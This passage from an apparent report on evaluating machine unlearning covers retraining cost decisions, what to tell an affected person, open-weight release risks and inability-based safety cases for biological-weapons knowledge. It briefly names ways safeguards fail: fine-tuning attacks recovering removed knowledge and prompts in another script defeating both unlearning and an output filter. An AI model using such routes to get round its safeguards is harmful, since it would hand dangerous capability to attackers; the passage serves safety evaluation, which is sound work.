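In such cases, the chance that the information remains helps determine whether retraining is worth the cost. Suppose retraining would cost 2 million euros and would certainly prevent a leak that would cost 5 million. If the chance that the information remains is 17 per cent, the expected loss from a leak is at most about 0.9 million, so retraining isn't worth the money. At 46 per cent, the expected loss is up to 2.3 million, which could justify retraining. The same test result can therefore lead to different decisions, depending on how likely the evaluator thought retention was before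 the test.

The calculation is less appropriate when the loss falls on someone else. The developer can tell Ana Keller which documents it dealt with, what the testers tried and what they found, but not that the information has left the model. If she is mainly worried that people might find out where she works, the developer should mention the two-step question.

Publishing the weights is a much harder decision, because the developer can't take them back or limit what people do with them. A negative result from prompts is almost no evidence about what an attacker could recover by fine-tuning the model. Even a negative result from fine-tuning is weak support for a permanent step. In tests of TAR, attacks that had failed for its developers succeeded when repeated.

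For dangerous knowledge, developers may want to use a negative result in a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. One form is the inability argument, which holds that the system couldn't cause the harm even if someone tried to make it do so. For a model that has unlearned facts about biological weapons, the argument needs at least three claims:

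- the model can't give serious help without the removed knowledge;
- attackers covered by the threat model can't recover that knowledge from the model;
- those attackers can't supply it themselves, in a prompt or through further training.

A negative result is relevant only to the claim about recovery. The other two claims can be false even if unlearning worked perfectly. An attacker who fine-tunes the model on published papers may recover nothing, since a model retrained without the removed data would learn just as much from them, but the attacker still ends up with a model that can help them. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* could use dangerous information supplied in a prompt.

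A developer who adds other safeguards can rely less on the model's inability. If there is a 17 per cent chance that the knowledge remains and a 10 per cent chance that an attacker can get past the output filter, the chance of both is 1.7 per cent if the two are independent. They may not be, because a prompt in another script might defeat both the unlearning and the filter, and the combined chance could be as high as 10 per cent. The evaluator should therefore test the model and the filter together as well as separately, and use the same controls for both.
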